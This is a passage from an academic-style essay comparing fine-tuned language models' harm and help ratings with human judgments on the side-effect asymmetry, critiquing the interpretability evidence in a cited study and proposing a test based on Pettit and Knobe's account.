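If the asymmetry has two sources, a model could share one with people but not the other. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* uses 80 stories from the study that proposed the two sources, so it is worth comparing its ratings for harm and help separately. The fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral gave ratings within about half a point of people's for harm but roughly two points higher than people's for help.

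These two models' ratings were closest to people's where emotion supposedly drives the human answer, and differed where people supposedly think about what is normal. One might expect the reverse from systems that learned the statistics of text. This evidence is only suggestive, because the human sample was so small and Gemma's two larger models showed a different pattern, exceeding people's harm ratings by more than two points. A better test would vary how common the helpful side effect is. If that changed people's ratings but not a model's, people and the model would be reaching their answers differently.

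The evidence from inside the models doesn't identify the procedure behind the asymmetry. Besides patching, Raimondi and colleagues compared the average activations for harmful and helpful stories at each layer. Where the difference was larger in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, they took this to suggest that the layer helps cause the asymmetry. But the two sets of stories use different words, so their activations would differ anyway, and fine-tuning could enlarge the difference without affecting the verdict. Ku and colleagues say that moving from correlation to cause in this way needs an intervention. The patching was an intervention, but it replaced too much of the model's state at once to identify a procedure.

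A researcher could test the algorithmic claim by choosing one account of how people make these judgments and looking for its parts in a model. On Pettit and Knobe's account, for example, people deny that the chairman helped intentionally because his indifference falls short of the welcoming attitude they expect of him. If a model works the same way, it should represent the expected attitude, and shifting that representation from welcoming to opposed, with everything else unchanged, should change the model's answer to "yes". That result would be good evidence that the model works as Pettit and Knobe think people do, but psychologists would still have to show that the account is right about people.
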